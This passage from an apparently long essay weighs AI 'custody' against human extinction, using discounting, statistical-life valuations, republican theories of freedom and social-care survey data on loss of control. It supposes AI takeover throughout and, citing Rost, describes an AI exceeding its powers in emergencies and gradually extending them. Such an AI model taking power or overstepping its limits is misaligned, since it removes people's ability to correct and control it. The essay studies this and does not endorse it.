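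The discounted total for the whole world is about 190 billion years of life, or 23 years per person. The average is 23 rather than 25 because discounting removes the most years from people who have the most left. It removes more than half of the years left to a child with 74 remaining, but only about a tenth of those left to an 80-year-old.

Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies discount future benefits at rates between 2% and 7%, partly because money has other uses and partly because people are impatient. The first reason makes sense for money, since a government can invest a dollar today and have more to spend later, but it is less convincing for life-years, which nobody can invest. Another reason to discount is that people may not live to enjoy a later benefit, but the life table already includes the chance of dying,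 so discounting for it would count the same risk twice.

The remaining reason to discount future years is impatience, which Bostrom calls "pure time preference". At a discount rate of 3% a year, the year when someone now aged 20 turns 70 counts for less than a quarter as much as the present year, though it will be no less good for the person living it. A hedonist who holds a person-affecting view therefore has little reason to discount it. Preferentialists could discount it if people do care less about their own distant future.

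Discounting can change which outcome is better only if the quality weight of a year in custody changes over time. Suppose custody starts with ten terrible years at a weight of −0.5, followed by 35 tolerable ones at 0.2. Without discounting, the terrible years total −5 and the tolerable ones +7, so custody is better than extinction by two ordinary years. At a 3% discount rate, the totals are −4.3 and +3.2, so extinction is better by about one ordinary year.

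### Diminishing value and priority for the worse off

Extra years might also be worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. If every year were equally valuable, they should be indifferent. Bostrom models this by making the value of a person's remaining years proportional to their number raised to the power of 0.74, an exponent drawn from research in health economics. Someone with 80 years left then has 1.67 times as much at stake as someone with 40, instead of twice as much.

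The curve shifts weight towards older people when it is applied to the years people have left. But it could also be applied to whole lives, which would shift weight towards the young if earlier decades are worth more. A ten-year-old who dies misses her second, third and fourth decades, while a 60-year-old has already had those and misses later ones.

| How the years count | Share of under-25s | Share of ages 25 to 49 | Share of ages 50 and over |
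|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equally | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| 3% less for each later year | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Diminishing value, counted from today | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| Diminishing value, counted from birth | 60% | 30% | 10% |

None of these choices changes each age group's share much. Under all of them, people under 25 have between about half and three-fifths of what is at stake, and people over 50 have at most a sixth. The choice would matter more if an AI spared one age group and killed everyone else.

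Prioritarians hold that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they need to know whether the young or the old are worse off. Bostrom discusses several answers. One is that people are badly off if they have few years left, which would give the old priority, and another is that they are badly off if they have lived only a few years, which would favor the young. Bostrom rejects the second idea with the case of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, it seems implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less so far.

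Bostrom thinks it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives, which makes the two claims equal. In an extinction, however, that comparison strongly favours the young. If everyone dies on the same day, a ten-year-old has lived ten years and a 70-year-old has lived 70, so giving priority to those with the shortest lives means caring most about sparing children.

A more extreme view is that a life is full at around 70 and that further years add little. On this view, the 580 million people aged 70 and over would lose almost nothing through extinction. Bostrom doubts this, partly because old people do not seem to agree. Tsevat and colleagues (1998), whom Bostrom cites, asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People aged 70 and over have only 6 billion of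 the 372 billion life-years, so ignoring their years would barely change the total. Discounting the years that younger people expect to live after 70 would reduce it more.

Prioritarians may also give more weight to the poor. The UN's regional figures suggest that people in poor countries have more years left on average than people in rich ones, though Bostrom says they have fewer, even though they are younger. The shortcut of subtracting median age from life expectancy at birth gives 45 years for Africa (64.4 minus 19.5) and 36.5 for Europe (79.6 minus 43.1). Both numbers are too low, but the error would be smaller in Europe, where few children die. Extra weight for the poor would therefore tend to favour the young as well.

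### What the years are worth in money

Governments regularly put a price on reducing the risk of death. They ask people how much they would pay for a little more safety, or look at the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

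In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, a figure typical of US agencies. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). That seems less strange because the payment protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more.

Valuing a life at $10 million and spreading that over 40 remaining years gives $250,000 per life-year. Jones uses the same reasoning to lower the value of a life to $7.5 million for a risk ten years away, when a 40-year-old will have 30 years left. At $250,000 per life-year, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to custody is worth $50,000 to the average American if custody has a quality weight of 0.5, and $10,000 if the weight is 0.1.

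How much a country should spend also depends on whether the spending works. Jones derives a formula for the best share of income to devote to reducing the risk, *s*:

**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 of goods and services a year, so a remaining life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, and the best share is slightly less than that.

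Jones's full model gives much higher numbers. Its main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction, which strikes after ten years. Spending can at most halve this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of the runs it was zero.

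These results give no weight to future generations, so presentists can accept them. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises Jones's main result from 15.8% to 29.5%.

The model's main weakness is that nobody knows how far spending would reduce the risk. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main case, it would be best to spend nothing. A smaller problem is that the method measures what people can afford as well as what they want. Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk* that estimates of the value of a life are about half as high in Europe as in the United States. Pricing all 372 billion life-years this way would make a year of a poor person's life count for less than a rich person's. A presentist who thinks everyone's years matter equally should compare global outcomes in life-years instead of dollars.

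### Is extinction the sum of individual deaths?

Chevalier's main objection is that Jones values extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths, and people may not value it that way. Figures for the value of a life come from risks such as car accidents, which kill some people and leave everyone else alive.

Chevalier looks for evidence in government spending on asteroid defense. The United States spent at most about $3 billion on this in the decade or so after 2015. Chevalier estimates that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 12 in a million. For 340 million Americans, that prevented about 4,000 expected deaths at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of Jones's figure.

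The calculation probably understates the implied value. Nearly half of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and the calculation counts such a strike on the United States as killing every American. Without these asteroids, the value is about $1.2 million per life, still only a sixth of Jones's $7.5 million.

Low spending might show that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths. Chevalier also suggests that spending may be low because the public finds it hard to judge very small risks, and because each country hopes others will pay for asteroid defence that protects everyone. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Government spending may therefore be a poor guide to how bad people think extinction would be.

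The objection has little force against a presentist, who counts only the people alive now as victims of extinction. On this view, humanity as a whole is not a further victim, so the sum of individual losses is the total loss. Someone with an impersonal view would also reject the sum, but because they think it is far too low.

A presentist need not measure the loss by the sum of 372 billion life-years, and could give priority to the worse off instead. The sum also leaves out two effects that would change how bad extinction is for people alive now. If everyone dies at once, nobody is left to grieve, so each death does less harm to others than a single death normally would. But people who see extinction coming may despair, much as Scheffler expects of people who know they are the last.

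### The cost of preventing a catastrophe

In 2018, Lewis examined whether reducing the risk of extinction could be good value even for someone who ignores future generations. The estimate assumed a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over a century, and a programme costing $1 billion a year that would cut the risk to 0.99%. Each life-year saved would cost between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. Lewis concluded that this was worse value than the best global health programmes but better than much of what rich countries spend on health care.

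These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Using 372 billion life-years instead of 247 billion would lower the mean cost to about $6,100. The assumed risk, one in 10,000 per year, matters far more. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade is about a hundred times higher. If the same money still cut the risk by the same proportion, each life-year would cost about a hundredth as much.

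Shulman and Thornley ask what the US government should spend to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They estimate that the average American has about a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Their proposals include arms control, AI safety research and better protection against pandemics, and would cost less than $400 billion in total over ten years.

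They assume that these measures would lower the probability of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since five billion deaths would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, that would prevent about 181,500 expected deaths. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

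Some of that benefit goes to children who are not yet born. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people alive in 2025. The share for the whole world is similar, since people alive in 2026 have about 300 billion of the 385 billion life-years at stake in 2035. Taking 80% of $646 billion leaves $517 billion, so the measures are worth their cost even to someone who counts only people alive now.

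The weakest step is the estimated reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many worlds like ours and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. But if the true figure were below about 0.08 points, the benefit to people alive today would not cover the $400 billion, at least with their low value of life and high discount rate.

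Their calculation also leaves out custody in which few people die, because it counts only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Preventing a takeover in which the AI spared everyone would therefore add nothing to the benefits, however badly people lived afterwards.

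## Whether loss of control makes a life worth less to the person living it

The 372 billion life-years that people alive in 2026 have left count in full only if a year in custody is as good as an ordinary free one. Losing control would probably make it worse, but under few theories of well-being would that loss alone make life no better than being dead. A quality weight of 0.8 shrinks the gap between custody and extinction by a fifth, to 298 billion life-years, and a weight of 0.5 halves it to 186 billion. Extinction is the better outcome for the people counted only if the average weight falls below 0.

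### How losing control could matter

Suppose Ana, from the earlier example, spends her remaining 40 years under an AI that nobody can overrule. Losing control might change how her life feels. It might take away something that is good for her however she feels about it, such as autonomy. Or it might wrong her without making her life worse.

Feelings affect the quality weight on any plausible theory, and hedonists think nothing else does. Ana might dread what the AI will do next, or lose interest in her work because the AI does it better. Or she might be relieved that something competent is in charge. If she enjoys her years in custody exactly as much as she would have enjoyed free ones, a hedonist gives them a weight of 1. If the AI also cures her back pain, the weight could be higher. A hedonist would therefore want to know how people feel when others control their lives, which psychologists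 have measured.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the list can include autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. A theorist who includes it has to lower Ana's weight even if she is perfectly cheerful. The size of the reduction depends on how much autonomy matters compared with the other goods on the list.

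Some philosophers deny that freedom of choice is valuable in itself. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues for this view with an impossibility theorem, a proof that several conditions cannot all hold together. Someone who accepts this can still value control for its results, since people who run their own lives can avoid what they dislike. On desire theories, Ana also loses something if she wants humans to be in charge and they are not.

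A person can also be wronged without being made worse off. Suppose a doctor vaccinates an adult who has refused vaccination, and the vaccine later saves her life. She is better off, but she still has a complaint against the doctor. In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, the philosopher David Velleman argues that respect for people's autonomy may require us to defer to their considered judgement about their own good, even when we have reason to think it mistaken.

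The formula for the gap leaves such wrongs out because it measures only welfare. Including them would not obviously favour extinction. An AI that kills everyone wrongs them too, and until they die it has the same power over them that it would have had in custody. It would be odd to conclude that Ana has less to complain about if the AI kills her on the first day than if it spares her, even though she would live under that power for less time.

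### A master who never interferes

The political philosopher Philip Pettit developed the best-known argument that people lose their freedom even under a kind ruler. He is a republican in an old sense of the word, which means he defines political freedom as having no master.

On a more common view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. The common view leads to two conclusions that republicans reject: that these slaves have a good deal of freedom, and that a slave who keeps out of trouble by learning to read the master's moods becomes freer over time.

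Pettit instead defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices that are yours to make. Interference is arbitrary if you have no control over it, so even an entirely predictable master can be arbitrary. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If Bob refuses to return it sooner, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes freedom as "not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other".

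The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to superintelligence in 2023. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) sets out Sparrow's argument. We should want to be free, which requires having no master. A superintelligence could interfere in our choices whenever it liked, and we could do nothing about it. So we should not want a superintelligence to exist, even a friendly one. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once said that, with luck, computers might "decide to keep us as pets", and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak has welcomed the prospect. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind.

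Sparrow considers several ways to avoid this problem. The AI might interfere only when this is good for us, but it would still be a dictator. It might ask people what they want and then do it, as elected governments do, but citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence. Or its designers might make it unable to want anything bad for us. Sparrow doubts that they could, and also doubts that a machine with such fixed desires would be a real agent. Luck finds the second doubt weak because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

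Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, agrees that a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. But Rost argues that republicans usually remedy domination by reforming institutions, for instance by narrowing an agency's powers or replacing its officials, and that there is no institution to reform if the domination comes from the difference in ability itself. Pettit developed republican theory for people of roughly similar abilities, and Rost thinks it would need new foundations before anyone could say what it means to contest the decisions of something so much more capable.

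### Whether an unfree life can still be good

Even if Sparrow is right that people in custody would be unfree, the quality weight falls only if being unfree makes their lives worse. Pettit's definition does not settle whether it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism treats freedom and well-being as separate matters. A slave who learns to handle his master is better off in some respect but no freer, and a reform that weakens masters' authority makes slaves freer without necessarily making them better off overall.

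Luck argues that domination by the right kind of AI might not be bad at all. In Luck's view, Sparrow's reasoning also implies that we should hope God does not exist, since God could overrule anyone and nobody could remove him from power. People who would welcome God's existence must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise about freedom, and holds that we should want the most freedom that still leaves someone able to stop us when that is right. In Luck's example, a friendly AI steps in when a decadent future humanity decides to attack every advanced alien civilisation it can find, and an AI that could not step in would be worse.

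The example is less useful for the quality weight, because Luck admits that stopping the attack is not better for humanity's own interests at the time. It shows that overruling people can be right, but not that doing so leaves them no worse off. Luck's comparison with parents is more relevant. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents unavoidably dominate their children, because taking away that power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Children can have very good years under people who could overrule them at any moment. But as Luck notes, children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, so an arrangement that suits a seven-year-old may still make Ana's life worse.

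Pettit seems to think that people can benefit from things they don't control. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused the economist Amartya Sen of an "athletic" picture of life, in which people fare well only through their own choices and efforts. Pettit (2001) defended Sen but conceded that the criticism would be damaging if it were accurate. Clean water benefits people who had no part in supplying it, and it would still benefit them if an AI ran the waterworks.

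A master is frightening partly because he might turn cruel. That risk lowers the weight on every theory, whether or not domination is bad in itself. Suppose Ana's 40 years in custody have a weight of 0.9 as long as the AI stays kind, but there is a 10% chance that it turns cruel halfway through and her last 20 years have a weight of −0.5. Her expected total is then 33.2 ordinary years instead of 36, and the average weight is 0.83. Sparrow also expects people to flatter the AI and to fear that their luck will run out, which would lower the weight too by making life feel worse. The republican view is distinctive in claiming that Ana would be unfree even if the risk were zero and she knew it.

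Any deduction for domination should also allow for how people live now. A weight of 1 stands for an ordinary year, and in many ordinary years people live under a government they can't vote out or work for a boss they dare not annoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) notes that domination comes in degrees, and describes a worry that it may be everywhere, because for almost anything you want to do, some group of people could stop you by acting together. If that were enough for domination, everyone would already be unfree and a takeover would change little. Republican theorists reply that a group dominates only if it is organised, or ready, to act together. An AI that holds all power clearly meets that condition, so although most people have already experienced some domination, custody would dominate them more completely than anything they have known.

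### Captives who have adapted

Suppose that 20 years after a takeover, people in custody say their lives are going well, and their answers suggest a weight of 0.9. They may have lowered their hopes to fit what the AI allows. If the people really do feel that good, a hedonist has no reason to correct the figure, but other theorists might.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest possible age. He can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other lives would be like, so he stays, although he might have been better off outside. Some desire theorists respond by counting only what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. What people would want is hard to check in custody, where the AI can decide which facts they learn. Their contentment is better evidence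 that their lives are going well if they can still read history and complain openly than if the AI has rewritten the books.

Most of the people a presentist counts would remember life before the takeover, so they would not be in the monk's position, at least at first. The worry applies best to young children. After a takeover in 2026, children now under five, who have about an eighth of all the life-years left, would grow up knowing nothing else.

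Outsiders should also correct what people say about their own lives only up to a point. Velleman thinks a person is usually the best judge of whether more of their life would be good for them. To some extent that judgement makes itself true, since liking or disliking parts of one's life can make them good or bad. If Ana takes up gardening because she can no longer be an engineer, and comes to love it, she has adapted, but her pleasure and skill are real.

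The monk may have missed a better life, but his case doesn't show that life in the monastery was worthless. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks the captives have adapted might cut their weight from 0.9 to 0.6. That removes a third of the remaining gap between custody and extinction, but custody is still far better.

### Control over humanity's future and over one's own day

If everyone had an equal share in deciding humanity's course, Ana's share would be one part in 8.3 billion. In practice she has even less, because a few governments and companies make most of the important decisions. If the AI lets her choose her work, her friends and where she lives, it is not obvious that she loses much.

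Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism show how much collective and personal control can differ. In the first, an empire gives the people of a colony no political rights but rarely interferes with them. After they win independence, their new government interferes with them more than the empire did. Republican theorists say the people are freer after independence, and many people agree. In the second, a community regulates every detail of its members' lives, but only through rules that everyone knows and no official can bend. Nobody there is at the mercy of a master, but most people would not want to live there.

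Everyday welfare looks worse in the regulated community than in the colony. Ana would notice every morning if someone else decided when she got up, but she might go weeks without thinking about who controls the solar system. This suggests that losing personal control should account for most of any reduction in the weight.

Collective control still benefits individuals who have almost no influence over how humans use it. It protects their personal freedom, because people who can remove their rulers can stop them from becoming cruel. The weight already includes the value of that protection, as part of the risk of later mistreatment. Collective control also gives some people's lives their purpose. A diplomat or a climate campaigner would lose more than Ana, because their work is to shape the future.

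Loss of control may also affect people's standing. Taking the vote away from one group of citizens insults them even if it changes no election. Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. In custody, Ana could still pass this test with her neighbours, since the AI has taken power from all of them alike, but none of them could pass it with the AI. Rost draws a related idea from political theory, that communities may reasonably prefer to govern themselves even when a higher authority would do it better.

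Suppose losing collective control makes each year of life worth 2% less to the average person. Over the remaining lives of everyone alive today, the loss adds up to 7.4 billion life-years. That is still only 2% of the gap between AI custody and extinction, because multiplying by the world's population increases the loss and the gap by the same factor.

### Four kinds of custody

How much control people lose depends on the regime. The table below uses invented weights to show how a hedonist and an objective-list theorist might judge four regimes. The list theorist attributes 0.1 of an ordinary year's value to a share in humanity's collective control, 0.3 to running one's own life, and 0.6 to everything else, including pleasure, friendship and knowledge. The numbers in brackets are the resulting gaps in billions of life-years, assuming the AI spares everyone and does not change their lifespans.

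| Regime | What people still decide | Hedonist | Objective-list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governing communities | Their daily lives and local laws | 1.0 (372) | 0.9 (335) |
| Managed institution | Small choices within a fixed routine | 0.8 (298) | 0.5 (186) |
| Confinement | Almost nothing | 0.4 (149) | 0.3 (112) |
| Altered minds | Only what the AI has made them want | 1.2 (446) | 0.2 (74) |

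In self-governing communities, people run their own towns, schools and courts, and the AI controls everything else. The hedonist sees no loss if people feel as good as before, and the list theorist subtracts only the 0.1 for collective control.

Such communities might not last. Rost describes how even an AI with a limited and lawful role in government could end up with a larger one. Legislatures might hand over more tasks because the AI does them well. It might exceed its powers in an emergency and win approval afterwards, or extend them gradually because policy areas overlap. An AI's role in a town in custody could grow in the same ways. If the town has a weight of 0.9 for 20 years and then becomes a managed institution with a weight of 0.5 for another 20, the average is 0.7.

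In a managed institution, the AI arranges housing, meals, exercise and medical care, much as the staff of a strict care home would. People are comfortable, but they don't plan their own days. The list theorist subtracts the full 0.4 for control, and another 0.1 because friendships and interests suffer under a fixed routine.

Hybrid theories of well-being could further lower the value of a life under AI custody. In the version that Intropi (2025) discusses in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, something benefits a person only if it is objectively good and the person endorses it, which roughly means taking part in it wholeheartedly. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that people are less likely to endorse what others force on them. Intropi gives the example of a flight attendant who exercises because her airline will take her off flights if she gains weight. She would have exercised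 anyway, a little less often and for her own sake, but the threat spoils her attitude to it.

Intropi extends the argument to cases where people have no alternative. If a state made it impossible to get cigarettes, some people might want to smoke more and care less about their health. An AI could remove options just as completely. But Olsaretti's claim is about how people tend to react, and it has exceptions. For example, people generally still value being well fed even when they have no choice about it. An AI trying to help its captives thrive could also offer them several sports and let them refuse every one.

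Confinement means a small space that people cannot leave, harsher than the shelter described earlier. The list theorist halves the other goods as well, from 0.6 to 0.3, because people lose places, activities and most of their friends. The hedonist's figure is low because people are bored and distressed. Pain, isolation or terror could push either number below 0, but then those conditions would cause most of the harm, rather than the loss of control.

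The theories differ most when the AI alters people's minds. If it changes their brains so that they feel wonderful all day, the hedonist gives their years a higher weight than free ones. Many philosophers reject this verdict because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives you whatever experiences you like best, such as writing a great novel, without your actually doing those things. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. The list theorist therefore counts only the pleasure in the altered years and gives them a weight of 0.2. Hedonists can reply that our dislike of the machine is an ordinary intuition that may be useful without being true.

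Simple desire theories also have trouble here, because an AI could give people new desires and then satisfy them. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that brings no pleasure but causes a strong craving for another dose every morning, with a free and unlimited supply to satisfy it. If satisfying more desires always made a life better, we would have reason to become addicted.

If the AI changes a person so severely that the change counts as death, that person no longer belongs to the share spared. If it changes a third of the population this severely, the share spared falls to two-thirds. Lowering the quality weight to account for those people as well would count their loss twice.

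### Whether loss of control alone could bring the weight to zero

For a hedonist, losing control can bring the weight to 0 only through its effect on how people feel. For an objective-list theorist who adds up the items on the list, losing autonomy leaves friendship, knowledge and pleasure in place. The total would fall to 0 only if those other goods just cancelled out the year's pains, which would mean that autonomy made up the whole value of an ordinary year.

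A theorist could instead make control a precondition, so that nothing is good for people who lack it. This view implies that young children's happy years are worth nothing to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being mentions the possibility of having one theory for adults and another for children. But even if the precondition applied only to adults, it is very hard to believe that people who spent their lives under absolute monarchs gained nothing from their marriages, crafts or jokes. A weaker precondition, requiring only some control over one's own day, is more plausible, but self-governing communities would satisfy it.

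The hybrid theory comes closest to a weight of 0. If people in custody endorsed nothing they did or received, none of it would benefit them. Losing endorsement could only cancel the good things in their lives, so a negative weight would also require something bad, such as pain. But captives would probably endorse some things. Someone who hates the AI's rule can still be wholeheartedly glad to see a friend. Some philosophers also deny that people must always endorse a good to benefit from it.

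People who risk death for freedom don't necessarily value life without it at zero or less, since they usually hope to win and may also be fighting for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". A person can hate a condition for what it is, and have every reason to escape it, without being better off dead.

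Custody can be worse than death for some people even if the average weight is above 0. Suppose that losing control lowers the value of each year of everyone's life by 0.4 of an ordinary year. Someone whose free years would have had a weight of 1 drops to 0.6. A chronically ill person whose free years would have had a weight of 0.3 drops to −0.1 unless the AI also treats the illness. If everyone had the same number of years left, custody would be no better overall than extinction only if there were at least six people at −0.1 for every one at 0.6.

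## Evidence from people whose lives are controlled by others

Nobody has lived in AI custody, so the closest measurements come from surveys about social care, the everyday help that disabled and older people get from others. In several of them, people judged how bad it would be to have no control over their daily lives. On the scales where zero means being dead, having no control lowers the quality weight of a year of life by 0.08 to 0.22. If nothing else changed, the weight would fall from 1 to between 0.92 and 0.78.

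### How people trade years for control

The main method is time trade-off. An interviewer describes a condition and asks whether the respondent would rather live in it for ten years or live for a shorter time with everything as good as possible. If the respondent finds eight of those best possible years as attractive as ten years in the condition, the condition gets a weight of 0.8.

Some conditions seem worse than being dead. For these, the interviewer offers ten good years followed by ten bad ones, and asks how many good years alone would be equally attractive. A person who answers six would give up four good years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the condition gets a weight of −0.4. The weight can't go below −1, even if the person would give up more than ten good years, so the method understates how bad torture would be.

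Time trade-off is tiring when a condition has many parts, so researchers often combine it with best-worst scaling. The respondent reads a list of statements about an imaginary life, such as "I feel as safe as I want" and "I have no control over my daily life", and picks the best and the worst. The more often people pick having no control as the worst, the lower its score. Researchers can use these choices to compare control with safety or food, but they still need time trade-offs to compare a life without control with being dead.

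### Control over daily life in England and Japan

*Outcomes of social care for adults* (Netten, Burge and colleagues, 2012) used both methods to set weights for the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), an English questionnaire for people who receive care. It covers eight areas of life, each with four levels: control, safety, food, personal cleanliness, the home, social contact, dignity and how people spend their time.

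About 1,000 members of the public made the best-worst choices. Out of all 32 levels, they rated having as much control as they wanted highest and having none lowest. The researchers set those two levels at 1 and 0 and placed the others between them. Then 117 people made time trade-offs for 64 combinations of levels, and a straight line fitted the results well:

**quality weight = 0.203 × sum of the eight scores − 0.466**

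Going from full control to none lowers the sum by 1 and so lowers the weight by 0.203, which means people would give up about two years in ten to get full control back. Having "adequate" control instead of as much as they want lowers the weight by only 0.016, and having some but not enough lowers it by 0.093.

The 0.203 comes from time trade-off judgements about whole lives, not about loss of control by itself, and the formula's estimates differed from the average judgement by about 0.09. The formula also gives losing control the same weight whether the rest of life is pleasant or awful. The researchers excluded people who rated every condition as worse than being dead but kept those who refused to give up any time at all, which may have pushed the weights up slightly.

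Shiroiwa, Moriyama and colleagues (2019), in *Development of Japanese utility weights for the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit*, repeated the exercise with 1,050 people in five Japanese cities. Having no control lowered the utility score by 0.221, close to the English figure. Japanese respondents thought having some control but not enough was almost as bad as having none. It lowered the score by 0.201, more than twice as much as in England.

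This would matter in the managed institution described earlier, where people make small choices within a fixed routine. Having "some control, but not enough" preserves more than half of the value of control under the English weights, but less than a tenth under the Japanese weights. Shiroiwa and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects *pin pin korori*, a Japanese ideal of a long, active life followed by a quick death. Translation may also have contributed, since a small change in wording could make "not enough" sound much worse.

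### A much lower figure from a newer questionnaire

The EQ Health and Wellbeing Short (EQ-HWB-S) is a nine-item questionnaire for comparing treatments and care services. Its items include control, pain, loneliness and sadness. For *Valuing the EQ Health and Wellbeing Short Using Time Trade-Off* (2023), Mukuria, Peasgood and colleagues interviewed 520 people in the UK by video. Each respondent valued seven conditions by time trade-off, then chose one condition from each of seven pairs.

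| Worst level of each item | Cost to the quality weight |
|---|---|
| Very severe physical pain | 0.372 |
| Unable to get around | 0.207 |
| Unable to do day-to-day activities | 0.199 |
| Sad or depressed most or all of the time | 0.173 |
| Lonely most or all of the time | 0.120 |
| Anxious most or all of the time | 0.092 |
| Exhausted most or all of the time | 0.082 |
| Feeling no control over day-to-day life most or all of the time | 0.082 |
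| Trouble concentrating often or more | 0.057 |

Lack of control lowers the score by 0.082 here, well under half the ASCOT figure. Other ways of analysing the same answers gave estimates between 0.068 and 0.083, so the choice of statistical model doesn't explain the gap.

Part of the explanation may be that ASCOT has no item for sadness or anxiety, so a person who imagines having no control may also imagine being miserable about it. The EQ-HWB-S has a separate item for sadness, so the 0.082 is the drop in value from losing control while mood stays the same. If losing control also left someone sad or depressed most of the time, the combined drop would be 0.255, slightly more than in either ASCOT survey. A hedonist would care most about the added sadness.

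The wording also differs, since ASCOT describes a person who has no control and the EQ-HWB-S describes how often someone *feels* that they have none. People may also have skimmed the longer list. The first items, mobility and daily activities, and the last, pain, all received high weights. Mukuria and colleagues say that the low weights for some other items might reflect a lack of attention to the whole description. Their study was a trial run of the method, and 66% of its participants aged 21 to 64 had a degree, compared with 42% of the UK population of that age.

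The low figure surprised the researchers because control had seemed important in the interviews and consultations that shaped the questionnaire. They also cite work in which disabled people gave control more importance, relative to physical health, than other people did. They leave the conflict with ASCOT for future research.

Later studies have not resolved it. Schneider, Ludwig and Marten (2026), in *Using the OPUF approach to create a value set for the EQ-HWB-S*, surveyed 658 people in the UK and Germany using a different method, in which respondents directly assign importance to each item. Pain, mobility and daily activities ranked highest in all four samples, two of which were patients with diabetes or rheumatic disease. But the relative importance of the items and the overall scale differed from those in the UK trial run.

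Control seems to matter more when people rate the lives they have. *Comparing Health, Health and Wellbeing (HWB), and Quality of Life (QoL)* (2026), a conference study covering the United States, the UK and Germany, related people's problems to ratings of their own quality of life. Problems with control were associated with a larger drop in ratings than pain was, with coefficients of −2.60 and −1.88. Only problems with daily activities and sadness had larger ones. This doesn't prove that lost control lowered the ratings, since people with little control may also be poorer or have worse health. But it suggests that people who imagine a painful life focus on the pain, while those who live with little control notice the lack of control in many parts of their day.

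### How stable the answers are

People find these questions hard. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (Moolla, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 220 Germans gave to the same online survey two weeks apart. Only 42% named the same problem as the worst both times, and the importance each person gave to control agreed poorly between the two occasions.

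The group's average loss from a given problem changed by only about 0.004, because individual changes in opposite directions cancelled out. This is reassuring for estimates of the custody-extinction gap, which depends on an average over billions of people. It is less helpful for judging whether custody would be worth living through for a particular person. A stable average can also be wrong if everyone misjudges the condition in the same way.

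The participants also chose twice between being dead and living with all nine problems at their worst. Both times, 117 people chose being dead and 69 chose living, while the other 34 changed their minds between the two. So even when everyone considered the same description, a large minority would rather go on living.

### Independence on scales where zero is not death

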